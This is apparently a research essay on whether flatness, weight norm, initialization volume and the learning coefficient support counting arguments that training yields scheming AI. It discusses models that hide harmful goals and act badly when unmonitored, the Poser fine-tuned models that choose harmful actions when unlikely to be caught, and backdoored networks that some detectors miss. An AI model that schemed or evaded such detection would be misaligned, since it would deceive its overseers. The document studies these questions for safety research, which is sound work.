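Counting arguments compare numbers of goals rather than individual models. Many goals would lead a model to scheme, and few would lead it to do what its developers intend, so schemers seem more likely. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. There are 19,999 possible sums, so if every function that fits these examples were equally likely, the network would get only about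 1 in 20,000 of the other problems right, but real networks do much better.

They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor one. Its results depend on how one divides the outcomes. For example, with only two outcomes, "schemer" and "not a schemer", each would get 50 percent.

In neural networks, counting functions and counting weights give very different probabilities. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a few dozen labelings had most of the probability when weights were sampled at random. So the overfitting example refutes a uniform distribution over functions but not a distribution over weights.

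Carlsmith replies that his argument is looser. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and because he doesn't know which properties training favors, he gives that possibility substantial weight. The absence of overfitting does show that training favors some property, but one would have to identify that property and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but it might favor schemers.

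Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. He proposes feeding random bits to a universal computer instead. A program whose essential logic takes n bits then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, because the later bits can be anything. Programs that memorize the data need more bits, so they are less likely, and this way of counting predicts generalization.

Schemers can be more likely as a class than the intended model even when each particular schemer is less likely. Suppose the intended goal takes 100 bits to specify. Specifying that a model has some long-term goal takes 80 bits, and specifying which one takes 40 more. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy Hubinger's conditions. Each particular schemer then has probability 2⁻¹²⁰, which makes it about a million times less likely than the intended model. But there are 2⁴⁰ schemers, with a total probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, so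 as a class they are about a million times more likely than the intended model.

Belrose answers that this distribution assigns exponentially more weight to short programs, which is a substantive assumption rather than indifference. She also sees no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to carry over to neural networks. Probability under the initialization distribution avoids the second problem because it is defined for networks, but nobody knows what probabilities it gives to different goals.

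Anyone stating the third premise therefore has to specify whether it compares individual models or classes. We can add the probabilities of a class's members to get the probability of the class. Sharpness and norm have no such rule, so a million schemers that each have a squared norm of 8 are no simpler by norm than one. The learning coefficient λ also doesn't depend on the size of a finite class. If a million separate regions have the same λ, their combined volume still shrinks with exponent λ, and only the constant in front grows.

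### A signal that never appears in training

A small network shows how the measures treat two models that agree on all the training data. Take again two copies of the two-weight network side by side,

f(x) = u1v1x1 + u2v2x2,

and train it to output x1. The second input, x2, is a sign that nobody is monitoring the model, and it is zero throughout training. A network with coefficient 0 on x2 ignores the sign, while one with coefficient 3 behaves differently when it appears. Both fit the training data perfectly.

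| Measure | Coefficient 0 on x2 | Coefficient 3 on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest trace of the training Hessian on the orbit | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive trace of the training loss | 2 | 2 |
| Learning coefficient of the training loss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Smallest squared norm | 2 | 8 |
| Probability of a coefficient on x2 within 0.1 of this value | 0.22 | 0.002 |

The first three measures depend on the training loss, which contains no information about x2. The other two favor the network that ignores the sign, but the comparison changes when we consider classes of networks. If weights are drawn from standard normal distributions, a network has a 0.78 probability of having a coefficient further than 0.1 from zero, so networks that react to the sign are together more than three times as likely as networks that nearly ignore it.

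Whether volume or weight norm predicts the result of training depends on how the model is trained. Because x2 is always zero, the gradients of u2 and v2 are also zero, so without weight decay these weights never change. The coefficient on x2 keeps its initial value, and volume predicts its distribution exactly. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the chance that the coefficient is further than 0.1 from zero falls from 78 percent to about 1 in 100,000. With enough weight decay, the coefficient shrinks to zero wherever it starts, as the smallest norm predicts, and the initial volume no longer matters.

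This is only a crude model of a schemer. A real schemer would have to infer whether anyone is monitoring it, probably with the same weights it uses to understand its tasks. Training would keep changing those weights.

### The measures and the premises

No measure meets all three premises without further assumptions:

| Measure | Is it well defined? | Does training favor low values? | Can it separate models that agree in training? |
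|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flatness | No, rescaling changes it | Only relative to the optimizer and its settings | Yes, but rescaling can reverse the order |
| Raw norm | No, rescaling changes it | With weight decay | Yes, but rescaling can reverse the order |
| Smallest norm | Yes, for a given architecture and coordinates | With enough weight decay | Yes |
| Adaptive and quotient flatness | Only for a chosen metric and the symmetries it respects | Proved only for certain optimizers | Sometimes, but the order depends on the metric |
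| Probability at initialization | Yes, for a given distribution over weights | Partly, in small experiments | Yes, if other inputs are included |
| Learning coefficient | Mostly, for smooth changes of the weights | Proved for Bayesian learning | Exact fits usually tie under the training loss |

For raw flatness and norm, the third premise has no definite truth value, because rescaling either network can reverse the order.

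The smallest norm over all equivalent weights removes this ambiguity, and weight decay links it directly to training. The third premise is hard to support, because a schemer might need smaller weights for its goal but larger weights for its reasoning. Nobody can compute the smallest norm for a large language model to find out which effect is larger.

For adaptive and quotient flatness, the first two premises conflict. A metric that respects the symmetries makes flatness well defined, but most optimizers don't use such a metric, so there is less reason to think training favors low values.

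Probability at initialization does best on the first premise, but there are doubts about the second. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that training needs to sample fairly only between low-loss regions, not within each one. They also suggest that optimizers such as Adam partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. If so, volume would be a weaker guide to language models, which developers usually train with Adam or similar methods, than to networks trained with SGD.

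A test by EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, also gave little support to volume as a predictor. The group trained networks with different activation functions and numbers of layers on modular addition, in which the answer is the sum's remainder after division by a fixed number. ReLU and GELU networks had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked, that is, generalized suddenly, long after fitting the training data. The group concluded that a single measure of complexity probably can't capture what a network is inclined to learn. These estimates have the same weaknesses as other estimates of local volume, so the result is stronger evidence against the estimator than against volume itself.

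For the learning coefficient, the second premise is a theorem about Bayesian learning. The negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner assigns to a region is approximately

nL + λ·log n,

where n is the number of examples and L is the loss at the region's minimum. With little data, the learner can prefer a simple solution with a higher loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* derives the point where the preference switches:

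n/log n = (difference in λ)/(difference in loss).

Suppose a schemer saves 50 parameters, so that its λ is lower by 25, but occasional mistakes in hiding its goal raise its loss by 0.0001. The learner then prefers the schemer up to about 3.8 million examples and the intended model after that. If the schemer makes no mistakes, the difference in loss is zero and more data never reverses the preference. (This ignores constant terms, which matter when n is small.)

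*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* extends the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the average shortfall in reward. This brings the formula closer to the training that worries Carlsmith most, in which models learn long tasks. But how the Bayesian distribution relates to the results of gradient descent is still an open question.

### Measures tied to a training setup

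A defender of flatness could drop the claim that flatness is a property of the function. The argument is about what training produces, so M could depend on the architecture, initialization, optimizer and settings. For example, we could run one training recipe many times and average the sharpness separately for runs that end with a schemer and runs that end with the intended goal. Both averages are definite numbers, so this version meets the first premise.

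The reply is correct, and a measure of this kind can support conclusions, such as that the step size limits which functions c·x the two-weight network can learn. This limit holds only for one architecture and step size, but someone training that network wouldn't need a more general one.

But establishing the third premise means comparing average sharpness, which takes enough runs of both kinds that we could simply count how often the recipe produces a schemer. We could even define M as the negative logarithm of the probability that the recipe produces a given network. The second premise would then be true by definition, but M would be Carlsmith's trivial simplicity, and nobody could establish the third premise without already knowing the conclusion. A measure tied to the setup is informative only if we can find its value without doing the runs, for example from a proof like the one about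 the step size or from smaller models that behave like the large one.

### Goals and functions

Even a well-defined measure of functions may reveal nothing about goals, because many functions can serve one goal. For example, two models that want to help their users may word their answers differently, and two schemers with the same goal may wait for different opportunities. A low M for one schemer therefore doesn't give a value of M for its goal unless we have a rule for combining all the functions that serve that goal.

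The reverse case, where two models compute the same function through different mechanisms, matters less. Belrose and Pope argue that a change of goal would have no practical consequences if it changed behavior in no possible situation. Carlsmith thinks that explicitly represented goals can help explain behavior, and one could want a measure that distinguishes the two mechanisms. But the two models would be equally safe or dangerous, since they would act alike in every situation.

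The main difficulty is that training data may not distinguish the goals. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. If those inputs resemble the training data, a well-behaved schemer and a model with the intended goal count as the same function, with a single probability. To separate them, we have to add inputs where their behavior would differ, such as a convincing opportunity to seize power, and M will depend on which inputs we add.

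Evidence that a measure predicts generalization doesn't fill this gap. Pakman and colleagues point out that generalization depends on the evaluation data as well as the training set. Most studies of flatness and volume evaluate networks on new examples of the same kind as the training data, and a schemer would also do well on those.

### Experiments on models with different goals

A few experiments compare these measures between models trained to behave differently. *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) provides a suitable set of models, made by fine-tuning 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on about 1,200 examples each. Half the models always choose harmless actions in role-play scenarios. The other half, trained to maximize money, reward or their own survival, choose harmful actions when they are unlikely to be caught. The task is to identify the harmful model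 in each of 324 pairs of one harmless and one harmful model, using only prompts on which both give the same answer. Adding noise to the models' internal activations identified it in 98 percent of the pairs, because the harmful models shifted more toward harmful answers.

In 2025, EleutherAI estimated the local volume of models from this set, using 25 random directions. It expected models that strategize to be more sensitive to weight changes and therefore have a smaller volume. Instead, the misaligned models were slightly less sensitive on average, and local volume was mediocre at distinguishing them from the other models. Restricting the weight changes to the layer where activation noise had worked did not help.

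The small difference is too unreliable to support a ranking, though taken at face value it favors the third premise for schemers, since lower sensitivity means a larger volume. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably differ little in scaling, but they also share most of what determines their volume. Clymer and colleagues also trained the harmful behavior directly, with different target answers for the two groups, so the comparison doesn't show which goal would have the larger volume if both fitted the same training data.

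EleutherAI also tried using local volume to detect individual inputs on which a model behaves unusually. Treating small volume as suspicious ranked a random unusual input above a random normal one 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and 76 percent for the best method based on activations. The group became more pessimistic about using local volume and had no plans to continue the work.

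Backdoored models are a second comparison, because they behave normally until a trigger appears in the input, much as a schemer waits for an opportunity. The results for ordinary curvature depend on how the backdoor was planted. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) cites one earlier study that found unusually large Hessian eigenvalues in backdoored networks, and another in which researchers edited the weights by hand and obtained eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller. In its own experiment with logistic regression, planting a backdoor through the training data barely changed the largest curvature with respect to the weights, while the curvature with respect to the inputs rose much more.

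*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) suggests why flatness can fail to reveal a backdoor. In a small test, researchers trained a model on clean images and then added a backdoor by further training. This further training changed the weights mostly in directions where the loss on clean data was flat. The clean data barely constrains these directions, like the weights on x2 in the small network.

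In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) report more success with a measure that moves the weights. They take a short series of SAM steps on random batches of training data and divide the squared sharpness by the loss at each step. Their score is the standard deviation of the logarithm of this ratio, and they report that it reliably flags backdoored models that ordinary sharpness and test accuracy miss.

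Tan and colleagues' explanation assumes that a backdoor leaves the gradients of different training examples poorly aligned, so they largely cancel when averaged over the whole dataset but not over small batches. A schemer need not have this property. Tan and colleagues say that some objectives may be statistically independent of the training set, and so can't be detected from the model and its training data alone. Their score also depends on the scaling of the weights. In the two-weight network, for example, SAM steps with a learning rate of 0.05 stay near (1, 1) but diverge from (10, 0.1).

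*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest comparison for the learning coefficient, λ. It describes training a network to move a mouse to cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimated λ rose at each transition. In the first phase it was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs.

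Here, the simpler and less successful policy had the lower λ. If the cheese had always been in the corner, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese could have earned the same reward, and a lower λ for the corner policy would have led a Bayesian learner to favor the wrong goal. But λ would need to be estimated again for that case, because moving the cheese changes the regret. The estimate also fell gradually during the last phase, although the policy hardly changed, so nearly the same policy received different values. Neither policy required the mouse to know that it was being trained, which is the part of scheming that Carlsmith expects to add complexity.
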